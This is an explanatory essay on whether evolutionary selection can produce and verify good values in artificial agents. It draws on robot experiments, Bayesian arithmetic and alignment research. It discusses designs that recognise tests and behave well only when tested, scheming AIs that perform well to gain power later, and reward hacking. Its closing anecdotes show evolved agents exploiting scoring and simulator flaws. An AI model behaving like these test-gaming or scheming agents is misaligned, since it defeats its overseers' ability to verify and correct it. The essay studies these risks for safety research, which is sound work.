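# Verifying the values of artificial agents produced by evolutionary selection

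## What is the proposal to obtain good values by evolutionary selection?

Evolutionary selection is a design method in which a computer program produces many candidate designs, tests each one, discards the low scorers, makes slightly altered copies of the rest and repeats the process, often for hundreds of generations. Engineers have used it to design circuits, robot controllers and software. The proposal is to use it to produce artificial agents with good values. Designers would need a test that well-behaved agents pass and enough computing power to run it on a great many candidates, but they would not need to know how to build good values into a machine.

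*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) traces the idea of evolving machines to Alan Turing, who suggested in the 1950s that intelligent machines would be too difficult for a person to design and that mutation and selective reproduction might produce them instead. Experiments with autonomous robots followed in the early 1990s. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered evolutionary selection as a source of values and mostly opposed it.

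### The search loop

Suppose a team wants a small helper robot that shares food with its neighbours, and decides to breed the robot's controller in simulation. The team could take most of its setup from an existing experiment. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) simulated groups of eight tiny wheeled robots in a half-metre-square arena with eight food items. A robot earned a reward by pushing an item to the white wall, and its controller determined whether it kept that reward or gave it to the other seven.

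1. Every candidate starts as a genotype, the inherited description that fixes how the agent works. Here it is a list of 33 numbers, the connection weights of a very small neural network. Six sensor readings and a constant go in, pass through three intermediate neurons, and come out as three numbers: left wheel speed, right wheel speed, and share or keep. In the first generation the weights are random, and so is the behaviour.
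2. The program builds a robot from each genotype and runs it in the selection environments, meaning the situations in which candidates earn their scores. Waibel and colleagues ran each group ten times, for 60 seconds a time.
3. A fitness function turns what happened into a number. The helper-robot team might award one point for every food item that a robot delivers and shares.
4. Genotypes with higher scores leave more copies. In the real experiment a robot's chance of passing on its genotype was proportional to its fitness; other programs copy only the top few.
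5. The program mixes pairs of the copied genotypes and changes some of the numbers at random. The new genotypes go back to step 2.

Waibel and colleagues did this with 1,600 robots per generation for 500 generations, without working out what each weight did.

The helper team's fitness function is invented. In the real experiment, a robot gained fitness from the items it kept and from the items that others shared with it, so a robot that shared gave up some fitness. The researchers varied the size of this loss and how closely related the robots in a group were (by filling groups with clones). Sharing spread whenever *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, where *r* is relatedness, *c* the fitness the giver loses and *b* the fitness the receivers gain. Evolutionary biologists call this Hamilton's rule. Among unrelated robots, sharing fell almost to zero. So robots with the same bodies and the same number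 of weights (33) evolved to be generous or stingy, depending on the scoring and the grouping.

A large part of the proposal's appeal is that a team breeding helpful agents can reward sharing directly, without waiting for kinship to produce it. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on how far natural selection is a good model for AI development, compares people's selection of AI systems to domestication. It argues that breeders with foresight can select for docility, obedience and non-aggression, whereas some writers expect selection to give AI the drives of wild animals, such as self-preservation and dominance. The paper adds that the more such planning steers the process, the less it resembles blind Darwinian evolution.

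### Bostrom's discussion

Bostrom treats evolutionary selection as one possible answer to what he calls the value-loading problem: how to cause an AI to pursue the goals its makers have in mind. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*, lists the alternatives he sets beside it. Programmers could write the values out by hand. They could use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a reward signal. They could have the AI acquire values from experience, roughly as people do, or give it temporary goals and replace them once it understands enough. Bostrom thinks writing values out by hand is hopeless for anything as rich as human values, since a word like "happiness" would have to come down in the end to operations on memory registers. Selection seems to offer a way around this. Evolution worked without a definition of happiness, and it has produced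 creatures with human values at least once. (How much that precedent supports is disputed.)

Bostrom then raises two objections. The first is that a powerful search may return a design that meets the formal criterion but not the intention behind it. He recounts a biology experiment in which researchers bred flour beetles for small population size. They got small populations, partly through lower fertility and slower development, and partly through more cannibalism. He thinks the same risk applies whether the target is a mind with ordinary human values, a perfectly moral one or a perfectly obedient one. A criterion that captured every dimension of what the designers want would remove the risk, but writing that criterion is itself the value-loading problem. The second objection is that the search tests candidates by running them, including bad ones, so a sufficiently capable bad candidate can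 act before anyone rejects it.

The other objection is that a search that imitated natural selection closely enough to produce human-like minds might wrong a great many of the minds it created and deleted, because natural selection involved an enormous amount of suffering. Bostrom calls this mind crime. Overall, he judges the method "less promising".

People who work on evolutionary search also worry about criteria. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, writes that the field has no procedure for specifying a complete fitness function, which would cover the moral intuitions, common sense and cultural norms that bear on how an agent should act among people. His example, borrowed from earlier work, is an evolved office-cleaning robot that earns fitness for each mess it cleans and so can raise its score by making messes. The food-sharing team could have the same problem.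 If each handover earned fitness, two robots could raise their score by passing one item back and forth until time ran out.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whose reply to Bostrom appears in *Superintelligence 20*, thinks the difficulty is overstated. An AI able to manipulate people would need to understand what people consider moral, so Davis expects this understanding to be among the easier things to achieve. The AI's designers could then instruct it to do nothing that most people on a chosen list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. For evolutionary selection, this suggests a fitness function in which a language model judges each candidate's conduct against a similar standard. This was unrealistic in 2014 but is now ordinary engineering. It somewhat weakens Bostrom's first objection, because nobody has to define "happiness" in terms of memory registers any more.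 But the judge still scores only conduct, so a candidate that behaves well in front of it for some unrelated reason gets the same score as one that cares about acting morally.

### Two gaps

A breeding programme can therefore go wrong in two places. First, the fitness function, which is the rule that decides which agents get copied, may not match the intended goal, which is what the designers want the agent to care about. The robots passing food back and forth are an example. They do exactly what the fitness function rewards, but it rewards the wrong behaviour.

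The other gap is between the fitness function and the goal the agent ends up with. Suppose the team fixes its rule so that a robot scores only when food reaches a hungry neighbour, but in every test the hungry neighbours happen to be waiting by the white wall. A controller that carries food to anything white will then get full marks. The robot still has the wrong goal of taking food to white things, even though the rule is now correct. A proxy goal is a goal like this one, which earned high fitness during selection but differs from the intended goal.

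*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms that most of the field now uses for these gaps. "Outer alignment" means closing the gap between what the programmers intend and the objective used in training. "Inner alignment" means closing the gap between that objective and the one a trained system pursues. In the paper's example of the inner problem, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behaviour in training is consistent with both. The paper is mainly about systems trained by gradient descent, but the distinction applies unchanged to evolutionary selection, and the paper uses biological evolution to explain it.

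The two problems need different remedies. More careful scoring narrows the gap between intention and rule but does nothing about the white wall. For that, the team needs tests in which hungry neighbours wait somewhere else, or a way to examine the controller. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once the search is over, a system's actions depend on its internal workings and no longer on the fitness function that selected it.

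### Value, behaviour and verification

Behaviour is what an agent does in the situations it meets, and anyone who runs a test can record it. Values are harder to define. If an agent works by comparing possible outcomes and choosing among them, its values are the standard it uses to compare them. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system an optimizer and argue that whether a system is one depends on its internal structure. They note that a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without optimizing for anything.

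The food-sharing robots are much closer to the bottle cap. Their network has no representation of a fed neighbour and never compares one outcome with another. Waibel and colleagues use "altruism" to mean the proportion of food items shared, which is all they measured. It is unclear whether a controller like this has values.

An evolved controller can have values in a thin sense, if a value may be a stable disposition. In this sense, a controller values an outcome when its behaviour keeps bringing that outcome about as circumstances change within a stated range. Hubinger and colleagues have a similar notion, the "behavioral objective", which is roughly the goal that a perfect observer would infer from the system's actions. They also point out that any object has a behavioural objective if "do whatever this object does" counts as one. To be useful, a description of the objective has to be shorter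 than a list of the agent's actions and has to predict actions that nobody has yet observed.

By that standard, a robot from one of the generous populations may well value sharing, but it does not value its neighbours' welfare, even in a thin sense. Its sensors register distances and wall colour but not hunger, and its network has no memory of past encounters. The robot would still share if its neighbours were already full or the food had gone bad.

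Verification means gathering evidence strong enough to justify a claim about what an agent values, including in situations not yet seen. A high fitness score is evidence only of how the agent behaves in the selection environments, so a claim about its values needs more support. For the 33-weight controller, that support is easy to get because the controller has six inputs and no memory. A programmer could step through a fine grid of sensor readings and map every region in which the robot shares. A language model has billions of weights and accepts any text as input, so nobody can map its behavior this way, and anyone making a claim about its values has to argue from samples of its behavior or from its internals.

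### Evolutionary search over agents in 2025 and 2026

Evolutionary search has recently come back into use on large systems, in two quite different forms. In the work described here, both select for getting tasks right rather than for values, but they show what a breeding programme for capable agents would probably look like.

One form of the proposal evolves an agent's program code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that began with a single coding agent, made up of a frozen language model and the code that gives it tools and a way of working. The system picks a parent from an archive, favouring high scorers that have few offspring so far. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code to produce a child. The system then tests the child on a coding benchmark. After 80 rounds, the best agent's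 score on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, had risen from 20% to 50%. Unlike the robot loop, this one doesn't rely on random variation, because a language model writes each change. It also keeps low scorers in the archive as possible parents, and discards only agents that no longer run or can no longer edit code. Zhang and colleagues warn that where a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They reported no sign of harmful behaviour in the agents it produced.

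Later systems keep this basic design but let more of it change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lets agents rewrite the procedure that generates improvements, and moves beyond coding to tasks such as reviewing papers and grading mathematics. In its main experiments, the rule for choosing parents and the evaluation stayed fixed, and agents could not change either. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how different agents in the archive approached the same task, and uses the comparison to decide what a new agent should inherit. In *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), an agent's overall score is a plain average over its tasks, which is typical. The selection step receives something close to a single number, however the agent got its results.

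The other form, evolution strategies, works on a language model's weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tuned every weight in models of up to 8 billion parameters. At each step they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to the weights of each, scored the copies' answers, and moved the original towards the noise that had scored well:

$$\theta_{t} = \theta_{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

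Here θ is the list of weights, α the step size, N the number of copies, εₙ the noise added to copy n, and Zₙ that copy's score relative to the average. No individual copy survives, so this is selection only in a loose sense. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, the method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement-learning run reached 32.5%. Qiu and colleagues also report that their method was less prone to exploiting flaws in the reward. That would be an advantage of selection, but their evidence comes mainly from one experiment in training models to give short answers.

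Gradient training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the objective, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Selection uses only the score of the whole agent, so anything that does not affect the score is free to drift. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) measured this drift in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They tuned the same 4-billion-parameter model by evolution strategies and by GRPO, a standard gradient-based reinforcement-learning method. Accuracy on the training tasks was similar, but the evolved model's weights had moved about 90 to 100 times as far. According to their analysis, nearly all of that movement is a random walk through directions that hardly matter to the task. The analysis gives the walk a squared length of α²dT/N after T steps, where d is the number of weights and N the number of copies. With their settings (α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30), the distance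 should be about 87, and they measured 87.28 after the first task.

The effect of this drift on a model's behavior is less clear. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found serious loss of earlier abilities. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that this result rests on a small training set, one training task and one held-out benchmark, so overfitting might explain it. Hoy and colleagues got mixed results. After four tasks, the evolved model had lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test while the GRPO model had gained 0.8, but on following instructions the evolved model had gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model had lost 1.3. None of these papers tested whether anything resembling a value had changed.

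The contrast with gradient training also has limits. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved that the simplest evolutionary scheme, which mutates one network slightly and accepts or rejects the result according to its loss, is equivalent to gradient descent with added noise as the mutations become very small. The equivalence does not extend to more complicated schemes, such as those that alter a network's structure. An archive of self-editing programs resembles gradient descent even less, because a single edit can replace an agent's whole way of working.

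## What does passing the selection tests show about an agent's motives?

Passing a test is evidence of a motive only if agents with other motives would have been less likely to pass. In the white-wall example, a controller that looks for hungry neighbours and one that looks for white things both get full marks, so the scores are no evidence of which one the team has bred.

### How a test changes the odds

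Bayes' theorem makes this exact. For two kinds of design, A and B,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{pass})}{P(B \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid A)}{P(\text{pass} \mid B)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, meaning how common A was relative to B among the candidates before the test. The second is A's pass rate divided by B's. If both kinds pass equally often, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Behaviourally equivalent designs act alike in every selection environment, whatever their motives, so their ratio is 1 on every test in the search. This stays true with a longer search or a higher pass mark.

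Suppose a generation contains 1,000 designs. Ten have the intended goal and take food to hungry neighbours. Fifty have a proxy goal and take food to white things. The other 940 do neither and mostly wander about. The first test puts the neighbours by the white wall. Designs with the intended goal and designs with the proxy goal each pass it 90% of the time (even a good controller gets stuck in a corner now and then), and wanderers pass 1% of the time by luck. A second test puts the neighbours in the middle of the arena. White-seekers now pass only 10% of the time, and the other rates stay the same. The expected numbers are:

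| Kind of design | At the start | After the first test | After both tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended goal | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Proxy goal | 50 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Neither | 940 | 9.4 | 0.1 |
| Share with the intended goal | 1% | 14% | 64% |

The first test removes 99% of the wanderers, but it leaves five white-seekers for every neighbour-seeker, the same ratio as before. Repeating it would remove the remaining wanderers, but the share of agents with the intended goal could approach but never exceed 10 in 60, or about 17%. Applying the second test once raises that share to 64%, because neighbour-seekers are nine times as likely as white-seekers to pass it.

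(The arithmetic treats luck on the two tests as independent. A wanderer that passed the first test because it happens to circle along the wall would be luckier than average if it met that test again.)

Somebody had to suspect the white wall before writing the second test. If the robots had microphones, another group of controllers might steer towards the sound of idling motors, where hungry robots tend to be. Those controllers would pass both tests, and their odds against the neighbour-seekers would stay the same until someone thought to test for motor sounds.

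### Designs that behave well only when tested

Suppose five of the wanderers are replaced with designs that can recognise a test and share food only during tests. These designs pass both tests 90% of the time, so about four of them survive, and the proportion of survivors with the intended goal drops from 64% to 48%.

More tests that these designs can recognise will not remove them. Moving the neighbours around repeatedly soon eliminates the white-seekers, but it reduces the test-recognisers at exactly the same rate as the designs with the intended goal. There were ten designs with the intended goal and five test-recognisers at the start, so the ratio stays at two to one. The share with the intended goal rises no higher than two thirds, and the test-recognisers, which made up 0.5% of the candidates, end up as a third of the survivors.

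Assuming equal pass rates may understate the test-recognisers' share of the survivors. If they concentrate on passing and succeed 99% of the time, while the designs with the intended goal still pass 90% of the time, the test-recognisers are in the majority by the eighth test. After 50 tests, they make up about 98% of the survivors.

Flawed scoring gives good reason to expect such a difference. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) considers a coding agent whose reward combines the test cases it passes with a score from another model. Some of the test cases are wrong, so an agent that wants the code to be right will lose points that an agent seeking points would get. In the paper's simplified picture, three kinds of motive earn the maximum reward. An agent might pursue reward itself, or something close to it. It might want something far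 off, such as a world full of paperclips, and perform well in order to be deployed. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow drives that happen to add up to high reward in training. The motive the developers intended is usually not among the three, but Mallen and Shlegeris don't think this rules it out, because real training doesn't push all the way to the maximum.

One proposed test would separate agents that want reward from agents that want to reach deployment. Developers credibly offer the agent a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward accepts the offer, even if it knows that developers will then try to train the tendency out. An agent that wants to reach deployment turns it down to avoid revealing its motives, and a well-meaning agent also turns it down. A refusal is therefore evidence against reward-seeking, but it doesn't help distinguish the other two motives.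 A test that the agent mistakes for real life, or evidence from the agent's internals, would help distinguish them. Disguising tests is getting harder, since some language models already recognise them.

### What a clean record bounds

A more modest goal is to estimate how often an agent misbehaves, whatever its motives. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials. The chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 300 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and no finite number of trials can show that it is zero.

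This bound applies only to the distribution of situations the trials were drawn from. If the hungry neighbours are by the white wall in every trial, a million trials without a failure show that failures are very rare in rooms like that, but they give no bound for a room where the neighbours are somewhere else.

Selection weakens the bound even within the tested distribution. If 1,000 designs each fail 1% of the time, each has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, so about 49 of them will. Each of those 49 records would normally support 95% confidence that the design's failure rate is below 1%, and for all 49 that conclusion is false. That confidence level is valid only for a design the team chose before looking at any results, whereas a search picks designs because of their results.

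A team can correct for this by running more trials. To keep the chance that any of *N* such designs passes below 5%, it needs about ln(20*N*)/*p* trials for each design. For 1,000 designs and a 1% failure rate, that is 986 trials each, compared with 299 for a single design. The 800,000 candidates in Waibel and colleagues' experiment would need only about 1,650 each. The number of trials per design grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the correction adds fairly few trials to each test.

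This calculation assumes that every candidate gets fresh situations. Many searches reuse the same situations in each generation, so designs can adapt to them. A design that had in effect memorised 1,650 rooms would have a perfect record but might fail in the next room it entered. The usual remedy is to test the winner in held-out environments, which played no part in deciding which designs were copied. The simple 3/*n* bound then applies again. But if the winner fails and the team keeps testing the next-best design until one passes, it is using the held-out environments for selection.

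### Why behaviour underdetermines goals

Even if the team had unlimited trials and knew exactly what the agent does in every situation in a given environment, they still could not tell from its behavior alone what the agent wants.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is for the agent. Even in the favourable case where the agent behaves optimally and the observer knows its whole policy, meaning what it does in each state, many reward functions make that policy optimal. These always include the one that assigns zero to everything, since every policy then earns the same reward. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.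 This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the observer has to assume it because it cannot be inferred from the behaviour.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change what the agent prefers. Observing the agent act optimally in enough different environments removes more of the ambiguity, which is why moving the hungry neighbours helps. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that a worse kind remains if the observer doesn't assume that the agent is rational.

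Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour, mistakes and biases included. The observer sees only the resulting policy π = *p*(*R*). For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π. Since the observer has the entire policy from the start, watching the agent for longer cannot help.

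The natural response is that most of these combinations are absurd and that a preference for simple explanations should eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together. Three odd explanations come out close to the simplest possible:

- The agent wants nothing, and its behaviour is pure reflex.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, and does it.
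- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and always picks the worst option by its own standard.

A fourth, more disturbing result is that any sensible explanation (*p*, *R*) has a mirror image (−*p*, −*R*) that produces the same behaviour and is about equally complex. If a robot feeds its neighbours, one explanation is that it wants them fed and is good at feeding them. The mirror image is that it wants them to starve but always chooses the worst action for achieving that, so it feeds them every time.

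If the team cares only about conduct, and the two robots act alike everywhere, the difference in their motives may not matter much. It begins to matter when the planner can change separately from the reward, as it might if the agent goes on learning after the search is over. If both robots learned to correct their mistakes, the starve-the-neighbours robot would become dangerous and the feed-the-neighbours robot would become more helpful. The theorem covers only inference from behaviour, and the team also has the robot's genotype, which might reveal a planner that works everything out backwards. People read each other's motives well enough, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must do it with shared assumptions about what reasonable people want, which no amount of observation supplies. It is doubtful that these assumptions fit an agent produced by a random search.

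### Where the prior odds come from

When two designs score the same, the team is more likely to get the one with the higher prior odds. In an evolutionary search, those odds depend on choices the team may have made without thinking about goals.

One influence on the prior odds is the encoding, the way a genotype describes an agent. Waibel and colleagues' robots cannot sense hunger, so no setting of their weights makes them seek out neighbours because those neighbours are hungry. The prior odds of that goal are zero, and multiplying them by any ratio of pass rates still gives zero. Adding a hunger sensor would make the goal possible, but if the sensor works only at close range and the white wall is visible from across the arena, far more settings of the weights will probably get food to the right place by using colour than by sensing hunger.

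Mutations determine which designs the search reaches, and in what order. Once white-seekers have taken over a population, a neighbour-seeker has to descend from one. If that takes several changes, and each change on its own makes the robot worse at delivering food, neighbour-seekers may never evolve. In systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a language model writes each change to an agent's code, the odds depend on the kinds of changes that model tends to write.

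The number of genotypes that produce each goal matters most when the search drifts, as it did in Hoy and colleagues' experiment. A lineage that drifts among genotypes with equal scores, with mutations equally likely in either direction, spends the same amount of time at every genotype it can reach in the long run. If nine in ten of those genotypes produce white-seekers, the lineage will consist of white-seekers about nine tenths of the time, even if it began with the intended goal. A large population drifts a little less evenly, because it favours genotypes whose mutants also tend to survive. For a 33-weight controller, a team could estimate the proportion of white-seekers directly by generating random genotypes until a few hundred passed the first test, then moving the neighbours and seeing what those few hundred did.

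For language models nobody can do this by brute force, and the discussion is more speculative. Mallen and Shlegeris list several influences besides reward. After reinforcement learning, models still behave a lot like the pretrained models they started from. Training may favour motives that take few parameters to represent or little reasoning to act on. Developers may have made the intended motive very salient, for example by training the model on a description of it. These influences favour different motives, and Mallen and Shlegeris don't try to quantify them.

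### Are there simply more bad goals than good ones?

Some writers have tried to estimate the prior odds by counting the goals that would lead an agent to pass. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. An AI with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to scheme, because power helps with almost any goal. The goals that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific. Many more goals therefore seem to lead to passing the tests by scheming than to passing them honestly, which makes a schemer a plausible result. Carlsmith put the probability at about 25% for a goal-directed AI that understands its own situation and has gone through standard training. The argument applies to breeding with little change, since a capable schemer would want to survive selection too.

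Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody in which a neural network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and practically all the functions that get the 992 examples right are wrong nearly everywhere else. Counting would therefore predict that the trained network fails on new sums, but networks trained on this task do well on them. The bad solutions do exist. Belrose and Pope cite work in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data. These networks usually lay quite close to the good ones, yet ordinary training did not find them.

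This is a good objection to counting functions or goals as if training picked one at random, but it is weaker in the white wall case. A network that adds correctly and one that has memorised 992 answers will perform differently on the next new sum. A neighbour-seeker and a white-seeker will both do perfectly in new rooms, as long as the neighbours there are also by the white wall. Both follow rules that generalise, so a strong tendency to learn such rules doesn't favour either. The evidence also concerns gradient descent rather than evolutionary selection. Selection may share some of gradient descent's biases, as Whitelam and colleagues' result for very small mutations suggests, but a search that drifts among equal scorers is closer to picking at random. However, it picks genotypes, not goals. Even if there are a thousand bad goals for every good one, more genotypes may produce the good one.

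Belrose and Pope's deeper objection is to the principle of indifference, the rule that equal ignorance calls for equal probabilities, because its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a more recent forum post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks two points on the circumference, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint anywhere in the disc. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is chosen. A breeding programme has a definite procedure for generating designs, so the probability that it produces agents with a particular kind of goal does have an answer, but that answer has to come from the procedure rather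 than from a list of conceivable goals.

The poster adds an analogy from biology in the comments. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce something as clever as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce something with legs, yet clever animals usually have legs. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, similarly compares counting arguments about AI to creationist arguments that useful proteins are too rare for evolution to have found. The comparison is fair in that selection is very good at finding rare things. But selection found legs because animals with legs left more offspring. In the disputed cases, two goals earn the same score, so selection doesn't favor either one.

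Carlsmith had already noted that counting goes wrong if it neglects the pressure that training applies. A schemer has to work out that good performance serves its real goal and keep looking for chances to defect, and this extra reasoning may lower its score. If so, schemers are not behaviourally equivalent to honest designs, and ordinary selection will slowly remove them. It is unclear how much lower their scores would be. In the example with five test-recognisers, if they passed 85% of the time and agents with the intended goal passed 90% of the time, it would take about 40 tests to raise the odds in favour of the intended goal from 2:1 to 20:1.

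Another objection is that there is no hidden goal to worry about. Belrose and Pope cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that natural selection can never determine whether a frog snaps at flies or at little black dots. In a pond where most of the dots are flies, a frog that targets flies and a frog that targets dots eat equally well. Fodor took this as a problem for Darwinism. Belrose and Pope side with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who thought it was a problem for Fodor because there is no precise inner goal to identify, and talk of goals only loosely describes patterns of behaviour. On this view, the task is to produce systems that behave well in every situation they are likely to meet, and a system that does so has the right goals in any sense that matters.

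They may well be right about the frog, but that does not help the team much, because the two robots still act differently once the neighbours leave the wall. The team can state the problem without the word "goal" by asking what each design would do in situations outside the tests. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's post, similarly argues that language models' motives are worth telling apart because AIs that act identically in training can act very differently afterwards. How much passing the tests shows about an agent therefore depends on whether they cover the situations it is likely to meet.

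The counting argument therefore gives us only a reason not to assume that the intended goal starts with good odds, and it doesn't establish what those odds are. To conclude that scheming is highly probable, we would need a further claim about how the search generates its designs.

### A model of selection between task and conduct

In *Alignment by Socialization* (November 2026), Brennan, Lo and Zhao work out how selection affects agents that must choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. The paper builds on Brennan and Lo's earlier work on how evolution shapes behaviour under risk.

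The model describes a lineage, a large population of copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy faces the same situation. A share *f* of the copies takes the task action (say, sending a document that the user urgently wants), and the rest take the conduct action (withholding it, because the recipient has no right to see it). The environment then rewards one action, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves *m* copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

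Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, since this succeeds 80% of the time. If every copy reasons like that, however, the whole lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct. A lineage survives by splitting. It grows by a factor of *mf* when the environment rewards the task and by *m*(1 − *f*) when it rewards conduct. If *p* is the frequency with which the environment rewards the task, the average growth rate, in logarithms, is

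$$\log m + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

A lineage grows fastest when *f* = *p*. When *p* = 0.8, it sends 80% of its copies to the task and 20% to conduct. Each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but the split keeps the lineage from losing all its copies at once.

Brennan and colleagues call the growth that any other split gives up its growth regret, and show that it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two frequencies, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

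$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, f) = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

When *p* is 0.8, a lineage that splits its copies evenly has a regret of 0.19, so in the long run it falls behind the best lineage by about 18% per generation. A lineage that sends 99% of its copies to the task has a regret of 0.43 and falls behind by about 35% per generation. If a lineage sends all of its copies to the task, its regret is infinite because it dies out.

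In a sandbox, a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent finished the task, *p* is 1 and the growth rate is just log *m* + log *f*. The more copies a lineage sends to the task, the faster it grows, so a lineage that never does anything else outgrows all the others. This is true whatever objectives the agents started with, because selection "acts only on what the agent does", as Brennan and colleagues put it. Outside the sandbox, that lineage lasts only until the first generation that rewards conduct, which takes five generations on average to arrive if conduct is rewarded a fifth of the time.

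The result is an example of the Bayesian argument. In a sandbox, an agent that cares about conduct but never sees a reason to act on that concern has the same growth rate as an agent that cares only about the task, so the odds between them don't change. Brennan and colleagues note, following earlier work, that selection multiplies the size of each lineage by its growth factor much as Bayesian updating multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the data. The table of 1,000 designs above therefore describes both what an observer should believe about the survivors and what the population contains.

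A breeding programme should include situations that reward conduct, so that task-only lineages die out during the search, where their failure does no harm. These situations need to come up often enough. If one generation in 1,000 rewards conduct, a task-only lineage has a 61% chance of going 500 generations without encountering one.

The extinction result also depends on every copy facing the same rewarded state. If the environment drew a separate state for each copy, a task-only lineage would lose a fifth of its copies in each generation but survive. It would also outgrow the lineage that splits 80/20, which would lose about a third. Many evolutionary searches are closer to this second case because they average each candidate's score over a range of situations. A task-only agent would then earn 80% of the marks and might well win. To remove it, a team would have to disqualify candidates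 that fail on conduct, not just lower their scores. Brennan and colleagues list other limits. The model has no agents that manipulate their evaluators, and its reward frequencies reflect what the evaluators actually reward, which may differ from what they should reward.

Their paper also suggests a way to distinguish agents that look alike in ordinary tests, by keeping the rule of conduct fixed and raising the value of the task. An agent that gives fixed weights to the rule and the task's value will break any rule if the task is valuable enough, whereas one that has learned to treat a whole class of situations alike will behave the same way whatever the task is worth. Brennan and colleagues tried this on small neural networks that were trained by gradient methods, not evolved. In the situations they examined, the environment had never rewarded breaking the rule, and the value of the task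 had never exceeded 3 in training. Within that range, the networks that had learned by repeating their own rewarded actions always followed the rule. When the value rose to 6, they broke it 69% of the time if they had trained on their full history and 83% of the time if they had trained on only the latest observation.

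## How do selected agents behave when conditions differ from the tests?

Some evolved agents keep working when conditions change, others stop working, and a few behave one way during tests and another way everywhere else. Researchers have seen all of this in simulated robots, circuits and digital organisms, usually while studying something else. The evidence on agents built on language models is newer and mostly concerns how well they code or whether they refuse harmful requests.

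### Evolved networks, circuits and organisms

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose evolutionary searches surprised them. In one, small neural networks were supposed to learn, within their own lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. A network scored well by eating the food and leaving the poison, and the edible objects changed at random every generation so that no network could inherit the answer. But the experimenters always presented food and poison alternately, so a network could get everything right by eating every second object. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input, which showed that they had not learned to tell food from poison. The experimenters fixed the problem by shuffling the order.

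In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software that exploited a fault in its simulator. The software controlled the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier, and the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious because the problem is hard. They braked so violently that the simulator could not store the value of the force. The value rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

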